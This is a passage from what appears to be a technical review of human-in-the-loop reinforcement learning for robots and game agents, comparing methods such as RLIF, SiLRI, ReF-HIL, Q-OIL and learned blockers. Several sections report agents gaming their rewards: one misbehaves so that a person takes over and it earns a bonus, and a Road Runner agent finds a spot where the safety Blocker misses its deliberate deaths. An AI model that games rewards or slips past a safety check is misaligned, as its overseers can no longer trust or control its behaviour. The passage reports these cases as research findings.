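HIL-SERL did much worse in later comparisons. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) let objects move up to 30 centimetres in each direction, where earlier work had allowed less than 10, and left the arm free to rotate. Under these conditions, HIL-SERL never hung a decorative knot on a hook, while HG-DAgger succeeded in 53 percent of trials. In the tests of Luo, Wang and colleagues, HIL-SERL scored between 0 and 17 percent on five tasks. The later papers were promoting their own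 methods, but they agree that storing takeovers and relying on the reward to separate good actions from bad ones is slow when the robot has a large space to explore.

### Penalising the steps that led to a takeover

HIL-SERL uses the person's actions but not the fact that the person stepped in. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) takes its training signal from the takeover instead of the person's actions. It gives a reward of −1 to the last step before a takeover and 0 to every other step, then trains on these rewards with ordinary reinforcement learning. The paper gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. The braking is a poor example to copy, but a car that learns to avoid takeovers will also avoid the situations that lead to them.

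The original method has no task reward, but a designer who has one can add the penalty to it:

R′(s,a) = R(s,a) − c if a takeover follows, and R(s,a) otherwise

With c = 1, the value of tilting the peg falls from 0.81 to −1 + 0.81 = −0.19. Keeping the peg upright still has a value of 0, which is now higher, so the arm will try it.

In simulation, Luo, Dong and colleagues tested experts who were bad at the task. The table shows results with the weakest expert on each task, scaled so that a good reference expert scores 100. An *informed* expert stepped in, with few exceptions, when a separate value function gave the expert's action a clearly higher value than the agent's.

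| Task | Expert's own score | RLIF, informed timing | RLIF, random timing | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen with a robot hand | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Two-legged walking | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| One-legged hopping | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

An agent can far outperform its supervisor if the supervisor is good at recognising mistakes. When the experimenters used a less accurate value function to time the takeovers, the agents did worse.

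The people in the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues did not time their takeovers like the informed expert. If a person steps in only after progress has stalled, the −1 penalty goes to the last step of the stall. If the mistake came five steps earlier, at most 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, of the penalty reaches it. Under Q-learning, none of the penalty reaches the mistake if the robot still has an untried action with a value of 0 at a step in between.

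Even so, RLIF worked with a human operator on a real robot arm. The arm learned in 20 minutes to insert a peg with 100 percent success, and it also learned to unfold a cloth with 95 percent success. The penalty evidently does not need perfect timing on every task. However, Teegavarapu and colleagues tested RLIF and HIL-SERL with four other people on two simulated tasks, and both methods failed to learn within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps allowed.

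### Preferring the person's action

A takeover also allows a direct comparison between what the person did and what the agent was about to do. Peng, Mo and colleagues (*Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, 2025) first tried to express this comparison as a reward of +1 for each step under human control. The agent learned nothing useful, because it could collect the reward by constantly misbehaving so that the person had to take over.

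A matching reward of −1 for the rejected action is not possible with these update rules. An update needs the state that follows the action, and nobody knows where the rejected action would have led, because the person prevented it. Peng and colleagues therefore assign values directly. When a person takes over, the critic minimises

[Q(s, person's action) − 1]² + [Q(s, robot's action) + 1]²

and on all stored steps it also minimises

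[Q(s,a) − γ max_a′ Q(s′,a′)]²

The last expression is the Q-learning error without a reward. It spreads the values of +1 and −1 to states where nobody intervened, so actions that lead towards the person's choices gain value. In driving simulators, agents trained this way did much better than agents trained for the same number of steps with the same underlying algorithm and a task reward.

Adding a task reward to this scheme is awkward because the labels fix the size of the Q-values as well as their order. In a game where a win is worth 500 points, a label of +1 would train the critic to treat the person's move as worth almost nothing. A learner that combines both sources needs only the order, which a rule could enforce by requiring the person's action to score higher than the robot's by some margin. Any such rule also depends on the person being right, and by the measurements of Teegavarapu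 and colleagues, between 30 and 48 percent of the comparisons would be wrong.

### Limiting how closely the robot follows a correction

*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* lets the robot depart from imperfect corrections more in some states than in others. Its method, SiLRI, fits a bell curve to the actions people took in each kind of state, with mean β(s) (here an action, not a combination weight) and spread σ(s). The robot should copy people where σ is small, such as when they always grip the knot the same way, and rely more on its own value estimates where σ is large, such as when they fumble differently each time they approach the hook.

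A separate network produces a multiplier λ(s), which is never negative, and the actor minimises

[ −Q(s, π(s)) + λ(s) × ‖π(s) − β(s)‖² ] / (λ(s) + 1)

where π(s) is the robot's action. With λ = 3, imitation gets three quarters of the weight and the critic one quarter. With λ = 0, only the critic counts. The multiplier rises when the squared distance between the robot's action and the person's average exceeds 6σ + 0.1, and otherwise falls.

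Suppose the squared distance between the robot's action and the human's is 0.5. Where people are consistent, with σ = 0.02, the limit is 0.22, so λ rises and pulls the robot back towards the human's action. Where people vary more, with σ = 0.1, the limit is 0.7, which allows the difference.

SiLRI hung the knot in every trial after an hour of training. HG-DAgger's success rate fell to 40 percent during training as it imitated a growing number of clumsy corrections. On another task, when the researchers replaced the multiplier with a constant 0.5, the robot learned just as fast at first and then got worse. When they removed the imitation term, the robot reached a similar level about 13 minutes later, so imitation mainly saved time.

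SiLRI assumes that consistent corrections are good corrections. If an operator makes the same mistake every time, σ is small, and SiLRI keeps the robot's actions close to the mistaken ones. In a test with a skilled operator, who needed 99 steps to push a block into place, and an unskilled one, who needed 125, SiLRI's results varied less between the two operators than HG-DAgger's did. The test had only two training runs per method and did not cover repeated mistakes.

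ReF-HIL, the 2026 system from Luo, Wang and colleagues, removes the pull towards the person's exact action. A network learns which actions are close to ones that people have taken, and draws a boundary around them. Inside this "fence", the robot follows its value estimates with no penalty for differing from the person. Outside it, the critic scores every action below a reference action learned from people, which steers the actor back inside.

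ReF-HIL also addresses the rescue problem. It trains a separate critic on successful demonstrations, some failures, and the parts of rescued episodes after the takeover, so the mistake before a rescue gets no credit for the success in this critic. The separate critic's estimates set a minimum value for the reference action in the main critic. ReF-HIL then takes up to ten robot actions from just before each takeover and pushes their average value below that of the reference action. In the peg example, keeping the peg upright would start with a value near 0.9 instead of 0, if the demonstrations covered it, and tilting would have to score lower.

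Covering ten steps suits people who intervene late, but it also lowers the value of any good actions in those steps. The operator can mark a state as unrecoverable, and the critics then learn the value of never succeeding from there.

| Task | ReF-HIL | HG-DAgger | SiLRI | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block into place | 100% | 87% | 55% | 17% |
| Unscrewing a cap | 100% | 77% | 37% | 2% |
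| Fitting a gear | 95% | 38% | 10% | 7% |
| Inserting a plug | 92% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Routing two cables | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0% |

Each result comes from 60 trials of a final policy. The paper's margins of error measure variation across repeated tests of that policy, not how much the results would vary if the robot were retrained from scratch. The differences on the harder tasks are still too large for variation in testing to explain.

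Removing the value guidance cut the success rate on the cable task from 95 to 47 percent. Removing the fence lowered the success rate on four tasks, but on the gear task it raised the rate from 95 to 100 percent and roughly halved the length of an episode. Luo, Wang and colleagues suggest that a task needing only small adjustments gains little from the fence and can lose good solutions outside it. They also restored an imitation penalty inside the fence for the cable task. After about 70 minutes, the robot succeeded 45 percent of the time with the penalty and 90 percent without it, in one training run each.

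### A bonus that does not spread backwards

Teegavarapu and colleagues found that corrections are helpful but unreliable, so their algorithm, Q-OIL, instead treats a correction as a suggestion about where to explore. Each step under human control earns a bonus b, which makes the robot more likely to try similar actions and learn from the task reward whether they work.

Paying people's actions a bonus resembles the +1 reward that failed for Peng and colleagues. Q-OIL avoids the failure by using two critics:

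Task critic: Q_task(s,a) moves towards r + γ Q_task(s′,a′)

Optimistic critic: Q_opt(s,a) moves towards r + bonus + γ Q_task(s′,a′)

The next action a′ comes from the robot's policy, and the bonus is b when a person was in control and 0 otherwise. The actor learns from the optimistic critic. That critic uses the task critic's estimate of future value, which excludes bonuses, so a bonus can raise only the value of the step where it was given.

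To see the effect in the peg example, let b = 0.2 and suppose the robot has learned to carry out all the moves. The last row gives the value of keeping the peg upright, the correct alternative to tilting it.

| Step | One critic with the bonus | Task critic | Optimistic critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt the peg (robot) | 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| Straighten it (person) | 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1 |
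| Push it in (robot) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Keep it upright | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With one critic, the bonus for straightening the peg raises the value of tilting it to 0.99, above the value of keeping it upright, so the robot learns to tilt the peg, an error the person used to correct. With two critics, straightening still gets its bonus, but the value of tilting stays below that of the correct move.

Teegavarapu and colleagues usually set the bonus b to 0.025, while success was worth 1. With their γ of 0.99, a single critic could value an endless series of these bonuses at 0.025 / 0.01 = 2.5, more than finishing the task, as in the reward loops that praise can create. On a 20 by 20 grid, the bonus in a single critic spread to every state the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck before the goal. In simulated robot tasks, Q-OIL worked about equally well for values of b from 0.01 to 0.5, while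 the version with one critic got worse as b increased.

The actor is also trained to imitate the person's actions, with a small weight of about 0.1. This made learning faster and steadier on the longer of the two tasks that people supervised in simulation.

Teegavarapu and colleagues argue that the bonus needs no schedule to fade, because takeovers become rarer and make up a shrinking share of stored experience. This is true on average, but less so for individual actions. If only the person has taken a certain action in a certain state, every stored example of it includes the bonus. The bonus for that action shrinks only when the robot repeats it and stores examples without the bonus.

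Four people then supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, for 48 runs in total. Q-OIL had the highest success rates and needed the fewest takeovers. On three tasks with a real robot arm and one supervisor, its success rates were 10 to 50 percent higher than those of the alternatives, and it needed almost 30 percent less human effort.

The researchers also used Q-OIL to improve a large pretrained robot model on two tasks that used two arms. The comparison method had the same reward and imitation term but no bonus.

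| | Q-OIL | Without the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a bag's side pocket | 50% of 30 trials | 0% of 30 trials |
| Steps under human control while learning this | 18.1% | 25.2% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | 70% of 10 trials | 30% of 10 trials |
| Steps under human control while learning this | 10.7% | 23.8% |

With ten trials per method, the coffee result could easily be due to chance. Lucky trials could not explain the bottle result, though repeating the training might give a smaller gap.

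Q-OIL's advantage also depended on how good the corrections were. In simulation, its lead was largest with the least competent supervisors. With perfect corrections, most methods learned quickly, and simply imitating the supervisor was competitive.

### When the reward itself needs correcting

All these methods rely on the task reward to correct the person's mistakes. For a real robot, that reward often comes from an image classifier that detects whether the task is finished. HIL-SERL's classifier was trained on about 1,200 images per task and was usually more than 95 percent accurate. At 95 percent accuracy, a classifier would make about five mistakes in an episode of 100 images if its errors were spread evenly. SiLRI therefore lets the operator correct false successes and missed successes during training, and retrains the classifier with the new labels.

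*EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for robots whose surroundings change. When the operator confirms a success, that image becomes a positive example, and all other images become provisional negatives. Images that only the classifier labels as successes never count as positive examples, so it cannot learn from its own false alarms. A new version of the classifier has to pass a test on images held back from training, and the system then moves only a tenth of the way towards it.

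This labelling rule is deliberately cautious, so it can mislabel successes. If the classifier recognises a success before the operator presses the button, the image goes into the negative set.

When the researchers changed the scene during training, the updated classifier's agreement with the operator dropped and then recovered, while the original classifier's agreement stayed low. The test images came from the same growing collection as the training images, so the recovery probably looks better than it would on new images. The full EvoHIL system outperformed HIL-SERL and several imitation methods across six tasks under changed lighting. But it also trained on artificially relit recordings, which the other methods did not have, so the comparison does not show how much the corrected reward contributed.

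EvoHIL also separates human and robot data more strictly than HIL-SERL does. The critic learns from both, but the actor imitates only human actions and applies its reward-based update only to the robot's actions.

### Blocking dangerous actions

Sometimes a person only needs to prevent an action. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) asked whether an agent could learn an Atari game without a single catastrophe. They defined catastrophes as moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner.

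Two of the researchers acted as overseers. The game ran slowly, and at every step the overseer saw the agent's proposed action. If it was catastrophic, the overseer sent a safe action to the game and gave the agent a penalty in place of the reward. After about four and a half hours, a neural network called the Blocker learned to imitate these decisions. It then took over for another 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed.

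Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With blocking, agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

An agent that received the penalties but was not blocked never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the agent stopped getting penalties once it avoided the forbidden zone, so it gradually forgot to avoid it and had to enter the zone again to relearn. When the researchers switched off both learning and random choice in a trained agent, it made no more attempts to enter the zone.

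Road Runner was harder because dying at the right moment let the agent replay part of the first level for more points. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait to be caught in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker did not recognise the danger. Correcting errors in the Blocker's 20,000 training labels took the researchers 20 minutes and cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

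Blocking also produces a misleading log that off-policy learning cannot correct. The agent proposes one action, the game receives another, and the agent learns as if its own action had led to the result. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that this changes the rules of the game from the agent's point of view, but they saw no harm to learning. The distortion matters little for a catastrophic action, because the penalty is meant to discourage that action anyway. Blocking a harmless action by mistake would discourage the agent from taking that action too.

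The main obstacle was human time, which they estimated as

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. The total was low because an untrained agent often tries forbidden moves. An agent that had already learned to avoid most of them would try one about once in 100,000 observations, and collecting 120 examples would take about 110 days. Agents that learn more efficiently, such as the robots that now train in an hour or two, shorten the time someone has to watch. But they also stop trying dangerous moves sooner, which leaves the Blocker with fewer examples to learn from.

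## What experiments in games have found

In a game, the score is the environment reward, so researchers can see directly whether human input helped. A computer can also easily replay a game thousands of times, and most people need only a short explanation before they can judge or advise a player. For example, *CREW* (2024), which describes a platform for experiments with human trainers, includes a one-sentence instruction for a hide-and-seek game, in which the trainer should help the agent catch the hider as quickly as possible.

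Much of the evidence on how reliable feedback is, how much of it to collect and when comes from versions of Pac-Man and Frogger small enough for their states to fit in a table. In larger games, a neural network has to generalise from the positions encountered in training to new ones.

### A human opponent in a board game

In *On Measuring the Impact of Human Actions in the Machine Learning* (2006), Kalles studied what a program learns from a human opponent. In the game, two players start from bases in opposite corners of a square board. Later experiments used an 8 by 8 board with ten pawns per player. A player wins by moving a pawn into the other base or when the opponent runs out of pawns. Pawns move one square horizontally or vertically and may not move back towards their own base. A pawn that cannot move is lost.

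One neural network learned to play white and another to play black. Each estimated the probability of winning after every possible move. The program chose the highest-rated move 90% of the time and a random move otherwise.

Training consisted of five stages of 10,000 self-play games each. In some batches, Kalles added ten games against a person to each stage, so a person played in 50 of the 50,050 games. The person always played white and usually ran a pawn up the board and then right, into black's base. In one batch the person let black win five games before playing to win, and in another let black win all ten.

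Kalles rewarded a lead in pawns in addition to the 100 points won or lost with each game. The pawn reward was at most 1 point at first and later up to 100. With the larger reward, black put up more resistance and white needed more and more moves to win. Kalles concluded that the reward for pawns should match their real effect on the result, since a player that keeps losing pawns is about to lose the game.

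### Human games before or after self-play

The main comparison was between two pairs of networks. One pair (batch 5) had human games from the start of training. The other (batch 8) first trained for 50,000 games without humans, then went through the same programme of self-play and human games. Each pair's white network then played 1,000 games against the other pair's black network.

Batch 5's white network beat batch 8's black network by 715 games to 285. Batch 8's white network beat batch 5's black network by 530 to 470. Overall, batch 5 won 1,185 of the 2,000 games, or 59 percent. Kalles calls the difference striking, but batch 8 won one of the two matches.

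Kalles attributes the result to "knowledge inertia", meaning that two networks that learn only from each other settle into a stable but poor way of playing that a few human games cannot easily change. The networks played poorly in the match that ended 715 to 285. White's wins took 291 moves on average and black's took 397, while a person can win this game in ten.

Kalles then repeated the experiment with stages of 1,000 self-play games instead of 10,000, still with ten human games per stage. This time the pair with human games from the start won 1,317 of 2,000 games, or 66 percent. Kalles also played the long-stage and short-stage networks against each other. Adding up all twelve matches gives each pair's total:

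| Start of training | Self-play games per stage | Self-play games in total | Human games | Wins out of 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With human games | 1,000 | 5,000 | 50 | 3,701 |
| With self-play only | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50 | 3,143 |
| With human games | 10,000 | 50,000 | 50 | 3,130 |
| With self-play only | 10,000 | 100,000 | 50 | 2,026 |

The totals fall as the amount of self-play rises, although the two middle pairs are nearly level. Batch 8 had twice as much self-play as batch 5 for the same 50 human games, which suggests another explanation for the original result: self-play may have diluted what the networks learned from the person, whatever the order.

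Kalles similarly concludes that human games should be close enough together that the program does not forget them, but far enough apart that each session teaches it something new. He considers how to spread a fixed number of human games more important than how many to add.

The evidence for this advice is thin. Each row of the table comes from a single training run. A thousand games measure the strength of those two networks well, but they do not show how much the result would change if Kalles trained them again. None of the twelve matches included a pair trained by self-play alone, so the matches compare ways of using human games but cannot show whether human games help.

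### Fewer human games, more teachers

*Player co-modelling in a strategy board game*, Kalles's follow-up, kept the short stages and cut the human games from ten per stage to one. In a tournament, the two pairs with ten human games per stage won 58 and 56 percent of their games, while the two pairs with only one per stage won 46 and 40 percent. The paper concludes that below some minimum of human involvement "no learning really occurs". This conclusion is too strong because, again, no purely self-taught pair took part. Of the two pairs with one human game per stage, the one that had first learned alone did better, which also weakens the case for knowledge inertia as a general rule.

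In both studies black learned more than white, although the person played white. Kalles attributes this to black's defeats, which change its estimates for the few moves near its own base, so it soon learns to defend. A later experiment replaced the person with a minimax program, which searches several moves ahead and assumes the best reply. While the program played white, black kept losing and learning from its losses. After the researchers removed the program, black overwhelmed the white network, which then had to adapt. They call this a pendulum effect. A strong opponent therefore mainly trains the side it plays against.

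Kalles and Ilias Fykouras next tested whether a program could combine what many people had taught it. In *Examples as Interaction*, 20 pupils (aged about 13) and 12 of their teachers each played 40 games against a fresh pair of networks, which took each pupil about an hour and a half. The researchers then held elimination tournaments in which the winning networks kept learning as they played, so that the final winner had learned something from its opponents.

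The teachers' combined player lost to all 12 of the original players. The pupils' combined player beat 12 of the 20 originals, ten of them comprehensively, and lost heavily to the other eight. Kalles and Fykouras conclude that merging dilutes what each person taught, which the teachers' result clearly supports, though the pupils' result is closer to a draw. After 10,000 more games of self-play, the teachers' combined player improved enough to beat the pupils' combined player, so the merged networks may have needed more practice. A player merged from five minimax-trained networks beat all five of them and both human-trained combinations.

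Later work with this game, such as *How game complexity affects the playing behavior of synthetic agents* (2018), turned to tournaments between artificial players. In other games, self-play needed much less human help than these experiments suggested. Kalles cites TD-Gammon, which reached the level of backgammon champions in the 1990s after 1.5 million games against itself. Backgammon's dice force a program into unfamiliar positions, and Kalles wanted the human opponent to do the same. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go, which have no dice, from self-play alone and beat the strongest existing programs. It used far more computing power than Kalles's networks and searched through possible moves, which they did not. Their poor equilibrium therefore reflects these limitations as much as the lack of a human teacher.

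### Fifteen minutes of feedback on Bowling

Atari Bowling is hard to learn from the score. The agent chooses one of four actions about 20 times a second, but the only choices that matter are where to release the ball and when to make it spin. The points for a strike arrive only at the end of the next turn.

Warnell and colleagues had nine people train Deep TAMER agents, which learned from human feedback and ignored the score. Each person played two games, practised giving feedback for 10 minutes, and then trained a new agent for 15 minutes with about 1,000 feedback signals. So that this little feedback would be enough, the researchers first used images from random play to train part of the network to compress two screen images into 100 numbers. The feedback then only had to train a small network on top of that part.

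The agents passed their trainers' average score after 7 minutes and a professional games tester's score after 15. Six of the nine agents beat their own trainers, and the other three matched theirs. Two standard deep learning agents, Double DQN and A3C, learned nothing useful from the score in 15 minutes. Even after days of training, agents of that generation scored between 35 and 70 points out of a possible 270. Nine other people trained agents with the original TAMER, but those agents also failed because its linear model was too simple to interpret the images.

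Warnell and colleagues tested only one game, Bowling. It is close to an ideal case for feedback because a trainer can see which pins fall and can recognise a good throw without being able to repeat it.

### Adding feedback to the score

*FRESH* (Xiao, Lu and colleagues, 2020) combined human feedback with the game's reward signal. The trainer reviewed recorded games, at reduced speed if necessary, so reaction time was not a problem. The trainer could mark actions and situations as good or bad, answer "not sure", or skip the rest of a recording.

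A feedback network learned to predict these judgements. It had ten separate outputs for actions and ten for situations, each trained on a different random sample of the labels. If the outputs disagreed too much, the system ignored the prediction. Otherwise it added a bonus to the score:

reward = game score + 0.2 (if the agent took the action predicted to be best) + 0.1 (if the new situation was predicted to be good)

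FRESH kept the weights constant, so the agent could learn to earn reward by repeating a loop of actions, which is a risk with reward shaping. The risk was greatest early in training, when the feedback network had seen few examples, so Xiao and colleagues added a penalty whenever the screen hardly changed from one step to the next.

They began with 500 labels in Bowling and 5,000 in Skiing, a game in which the player steers downhill through gates and learns only at the end how many it passed. They collected more every 30 games. The scores are averages over five runs:

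| Agent | Bowling | Skiing |
|---|---|---|
| FRESH (feedback and score) | 187 | −4,400 |
| Deep TAMER (feedback only) | about 180 | not tested |
| Double DQN (score only) | 70.5 | far below FRESH |
| Human expert | about 154 | about −4,400 |

In Bowling, a system that learned from both human feedback and the game score beat one that used feedback alone by at most a few points, and the two systems had different trainers and different kinds of labels. Skiing gives better evidence for combining the two sources, because FRESH outscored an agent that only followed its feedback network.

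Xiao and colleagues also used FRESH to test which human labels are useful. When they reused the Bowling labels, the labels on actions alone worked almost as well as the full set, while the labels on states alone did not produce a good player. This is consistent with Knox and Stone's suggestion that people mostly use feedback to compare actions, not states. A network with only one output for each kind of label did worse than a human expert on average, and its results varied more.

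In FRESH, people gave about one "good" label for every five "bad", which is much harsher than in Sophie's Kitchen, where about 70 percent of rewards were positive. This is partly because many of the FRESH recordings came from random play. People judging a recording may also feel no wish to encourage the learner, but nobody has compared live and recorded feedback directly in this setting.

Agents no longer need human feedback to reach a high score in Bowling, although both papers describe the game as too hard for agents without human help. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 became the first agent to beat the standard human score in all 57 games of the Atari benchmark, including Bowling and Skiing. Two years later, a successor called MEME did the same with about 390 million frames per game, or about 75 days of continuous play at normal speed. Fifteen minutes of human feedback can still replace a very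 large amount of practice.

### When the trainer leaves

People rarely stay until an agent has finished learning. In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) designed an agent for that situation. It uses action biasing with two neural networks, one trained on the environment reward and the other on the human feedback. The feedback's weight β starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.9999 at every step, so it halves about every 7,000 steps.

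The two test games were much simpler than Atari. In Maze, the agent had to reach a goal on an 8 by 8 grid, and in Taxi it had to pick up and deliver a passenger on a 5 by 5 grid. The agents received coordinates or the contents of neighbouring squares instead of screen images. A simulated teacher gave +1 when a move shortened the straight-line grid distance to the target and −1 otherwise. Its feedback could arrive up to two steps late, and the agent assumed a slightly wrong distribution for the delay.

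Over 30 runs, DQN-TAMER did better than an ordinary deep Q-network (DQN), Deep TAMER, and a DQN with the feedback added to its reward (reward shaping). When feedback stopped after 30 episodes, Deep TAMER stopped improving, while DQN-TAMER kept learning from the reward. Delaying the feedback affected reward shaping the most, eliminating its advantage over the ordinary DQN.

This teacher also suited reward shaping unusually well because it gave +1 for a step towards the goal and −1 for the step back, so the agent gained almost nothing by going back and forth. Real trainers who mostly praise would not cancel out the reward in this way. However, the teacher's rule ignored walls, so it punished any detour that the maze required. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) questions whether such feedback represents people, whose judgements lean positive, depend on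 the agent's current behaviour and change over time.

In one demonstration, Arakawa and colleagues used a camera to read a real person's facial expressions while a small robot car learned to get through a maze. A happy face counted as +1 and an angry or sad one as −1. The car learned even though the software misread about 15 percent of expressions. The demonstration shows that the method can work with a person, but it had no comparison group to show how much the person's expressions helped.

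### Fifty trainers and three games

Most studies with live trainers involve fewer than ten people, often including the researchers. Zhang and colleagues had 50 adults with no knowledge of the algorithm train agents using GUIDE, their 2024 system. In each game, GUIDE adds the trainer's mouse ratings to the environment reward for ten minutes, then its feedback model supplies the ratings for ten more.

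The agents saw images and chose from a continuous range of actions. In Find Treasure, the agent explored a maze it could only partly see. In Hide-and-Seek, it chased a moving opponent. Both games gave +10 for success and −1 for every step, and each Find Treasure episode had a 15-second limit. The third game was a modified version of Bowling.

Like the FRESH experiments, this study compared feedback alone, reward alone and both together on the same games. In the two maze games, combining feedback with reward raised the success rate by up to 30 percent over DDPG, the same learning algorithm without feedback. The agents trained with both reached DDPG's level in half the training time. On average across all 50 trainers, they also beat a modernised Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points.

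GUIDE and Deep TAMER differed in their feedback interfaces as well as their learning methods, so some of the 40-point difference may come from the interface. Deep TAMER's trainers gave separate positive and negative signals, while GUIDE's trainers could express degrees of approval at every moment. The comparison with DDPG is easier to interpret, but it lasted only 20 minutes. It shows that GUIDE learned faster, not whether DDPG would have caught up with more training.

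After two minutes of feedback, GUIDE's agents explored the maze more efficiently than DDPG's, but by the end of training the two explored about equally well. People therefore seem to have taught the agents early to explore, which they would eventually have learned from the sparse reward alone.

In Bowling, all the methods did about equally well, even though Deep TAMER had become known for its results in that game. Human feedback probably added little because the reward came so quickly in the modified version of the game. The agent now made one decision per roll, setting the ball's starting position and spin, and received its points right after the roll.

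Before training the agents, participants took six short tests of abilities such as reaction speed and mental rotation of shapes. The 15 people with the highest scores trained better agents than the group as a whole. Zhang and colleagues report a significant correlation between test rank and agent performance, but the size of the effect is unknown because the printed value is 7.522, and a correlation cannot exceed 1.

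A hand-written reward for exploring and then for approaching the target worked better than feedback from the average trainer. Zhang and colleagues treat it as an upper limit for human feedback. Such a reward is the better choice when an expert can write one, so human trainers are most useful in tasks where nobody knows how.

### Spoken directions in a Minecraft-style game

Advice can help an agent more than feedback in a game where the best route is obvious to a person. In *Newtonian Action Advice*, Krening and Feigh (2018) built an agent for Radiation World, a game with a Minecraft-style setting. The agent has to find an injured person and bring them to an exit without walking through radiation. When the trainer says "up", "down", "left" or "right", the agent immediately moves in that direction for a set number of steps and stores the advice for every state it passes through. Wherever it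 has no advice, it learns from the environment reward.

When advice lasted five steps, a simulated trainer needed only two words, "down" and "right", for the agent to finish in ten steps and score 102 points in every episode. With four words, the agent took a safer route, away from the radiation, and finished in 12 steps with 100 points. The safer route scores lower, but a person might well prefer it. An agent that gradually replaced the advice with its own estimates would drift back to the shorter route. This agent follows the advice until the trainer changes it, so it also never corrects bad advice by itself.

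Krening and Feigh then found a case in which their simulated trainer was misleading. When it gave advice at random on 20 percent of steps, agents that followed each piece of advice for five steps did worse than agents that followed it for one. They kept walking into walls, and the trainer rarely corrected them. A person would have noticed and given new advice. If the researchers had relied on the simulation, they might have dropped the five-step setting, which people find most natural.

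In one experiment, 24 people without machine learning expertise trained both an agent that learned from spoken advice and one that used policy shaping, which learned from spoken praise and criticism. The amount of input people gave the two agents did not differ significantly. The advice agent took less time to train, needed fewer steps and earned more reward, and people found it less frustrating and more intelligent. The comparison favours advice in one respect, because a spoken direction applied to several steps while a word of praise applied to only one action.

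### Comparing the results

The gains cannot be ranked by size, because each study used its own game, baseline and unit of input. The table includes the main results from Pac-Man, Frogger and Atari blocking.

| Game | Teacher | Input and amount | Method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalles's board game | Person | 50 games as opponent | Self-play from game rewards | 59 to 66% of wins for starting with human games instead of self-play |
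| Atari Bowling | 9 people | Feedback, 15 minutes each | Deep TAMER, without the score | About 180 points, against 70.5 for Double DQN |
| Atari Bowling | People | 500 labels at first, then more | FRESH, reward shaping | 187 points, against 70.5 |
| Atari Skiing | People | 5,000 labels at first, then more | FRESH, reward shaping | Level with a human expert |
| Find Treasure, Hide-and-Seek | 50 people | Continuous ratings, 10 minutes per game | GUIDE, reward shaping | Success up to 30% higher than DDPG |
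| Radiation World | 24 people | Spoken directions, as many as they liked | Newtonian Action Advice | More reward than policy shaping with equal input |
| Small Pac-Man | 10 people | Feedback on about 1% of steps | Yu and colleagues' adaptive algorithm | Learned faster than with any single method |
| Pong, Space Invaders | 2 researchers | Blocking, about 4.5 hours in Pong | Learned Blocker | No catastrophes, against more than 10,000 |
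| Maze, Taxi | Simulated | Feedback for 30 episodes | DQN-TAMER, action biasing | Learned faster than DQN |
| Small Pac-Man, Frogger | Simulated | Labels on 10 to 100% of steps | Advise, policy shaping | Large with perfect labels, about zero at 55% accuracy |
| Full Pac-Man | Simulated | 1,000 pieces of advice | Mistake correcting | Learned faster than alone |

The studies with the most precise control over the amount, accuracy or timing of input use simulated teachers. Studies with people mostly compare one complete system with a baseline. Together, they support the claim that people can speed up learning in games with sparse or delayed rewards, but they provide much less evidence about which part of a system causes the improvement.

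Some features of games make human input look more useful than it would be elsewhere. The trainer usually sees everything relevant on one screen and knows what counts as winning. Researchers can also slow the game down, pause it or replay it, as FRESH did, whereas trainers have to judge a moving car or robot at full speed.

Other features make human input look less useful. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, point out that faster computers do not make real-world experience easier to gather. A robot that acts ten times a second needs nearly 17 minutes to take 10,000 actions, however fast its processor is, and a car cannot learn mountain roads by failing a thousand times. A robot with one afternoon to learn a task may badly need a trainer, even if an agent that can play Bowling for the equivalent of 75 days does not.

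Most of these agents also played the same game, often the same level, in training and testing. Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl (2017), in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language*, studied what carries over to a new level. They linked descriptions of moves in one Frogger map to the nine squares around the frog, then used those links to guide agents on three unfamiliar maps. These agents did better than agents using Q-learning or policy shaping based only on recorded moves. But a program generated the descriptions, so the experiment did not test whether the looser, less consistent language of real players would transfer as well.

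## Designing repeated trials and judging their results

The game experiments are hard to compare, partly because each team chose its own baselines, measures and number of runs. Anyone planning a new experiment has to make the same choices, ideally before the first run, when the results cannot yet influence them.

### Fixing the question

The question of whether human feedback helps is testable only if it specifies who gives the feedback, how much they give, on which task, and what the comparison is. For example, after ten minutes of feedback from someone who has never trained an agent, does an agent in the small Pac-Man game collect more reward over 2,000 games than an agent without a trainer?

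In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) distinguish demonstrations from scientific studies. A demonstration shows that something is possible, so one successful run may be enough. The robot car that learned a maze from facial expressions was a demonstration. A claim that one way of using feedback beats another needs a scientific study, which tests a hypothesis and controls for other explanations.

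### Choosing baselines and tuning them equally

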